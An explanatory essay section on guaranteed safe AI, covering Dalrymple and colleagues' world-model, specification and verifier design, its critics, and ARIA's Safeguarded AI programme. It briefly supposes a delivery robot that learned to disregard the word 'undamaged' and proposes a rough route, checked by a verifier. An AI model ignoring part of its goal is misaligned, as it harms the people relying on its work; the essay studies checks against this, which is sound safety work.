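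### Guaranteed safe AI

Another approach is to check an AI system's actions without relying on what the system has learned to pursue. David Dalrymple and colleagues call this guaranteed safe AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their design has three parts:

- A world model describes what would happen if the system acted as proposed.
- A safety specification states what must or must not happen.
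- A verifier proves that the proposal meets the specification in that model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The haulier's specification could allow the parcel at most a 1 per cent chance of arriving damaged. A robot that had learned to disregard the word "undamaged" might still propose the rough track, but the verifier would reject it.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A specification written in plain language and interpreted by a black-box AI is at level 2. A logical formula that relies on neural networks to recognise things such as damage is at level 4. Level 7 would cover everything people might want in every situation. They rank world models on a separate scale, where a learned black-box simulator is at level 1 and a causal model that human experts have fully checked is at level 3.

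The guarantee also depends on how often the world model is wrong. If the probability of an error is at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of error, the chance of making no errors is about 90 per cent over 100 steps and 37 per cent over 1,000. This is one reason to verify short stretches of activity and check again after each one.

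Critics object that building an adequate world model is the hard part. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, said "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. His example is a proposal to prove that machines make only DNA that is safe for humans, which would require far more biology than anyone knows. Andrew Dickson adds in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such proofs are only about simplified models. The engineers who verified software for the Mars lander Perseverance, for instance, did not prove that it would land safely.

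Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. That may be true, but the AI's own model could be far too complicated for people to check. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy for readability.

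However, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, argues that the model doesn't have to predict everything exactly, as long as it sets limits that the real world stays within. A model of the truck could allow any braking force up to some maximum, and the verifier would check that the parcel survives every force in that range. But wide limits can rule out good plans, as overly cautious learned preconditions do.

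The same reply concedes that formally verified systems currently take a lot of labour to build and are simpler than those the proposal needs. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme to reduce that labour. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, one of its teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. Knowledge engineers did much of this same work for expert systems.

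AI may now do more of the modelling and proving. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that the programme had dropped plans to develop specialised AI because general models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. But in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan, Ammann expects that as proofs scale up, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions that people have to check. She says the programme still wants tools that help draw out unspoken knowledge.

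ARIA has also cancelled a planned round of funding for physical applications and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. It attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI and the urgent need to defend against attacks, so the change isn't evidence that physical models were too expensive. Software is still an easier place to start, because a program's code already describes much of what the verifier has to model.

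The haulier could reduce the work by choosing a narrower specification. If tests show that a packed vase survives shocks of up to 5 g (five times the force of gravity), the verifier could check that every shock would stay below 3 g. A sensor could measure the shocks on the road, and nobody would have to define every kind of damage. But someone would still have to run the tests and model the roads, and the specification would not cover other kinds of damage, such as the parcel getting wet.
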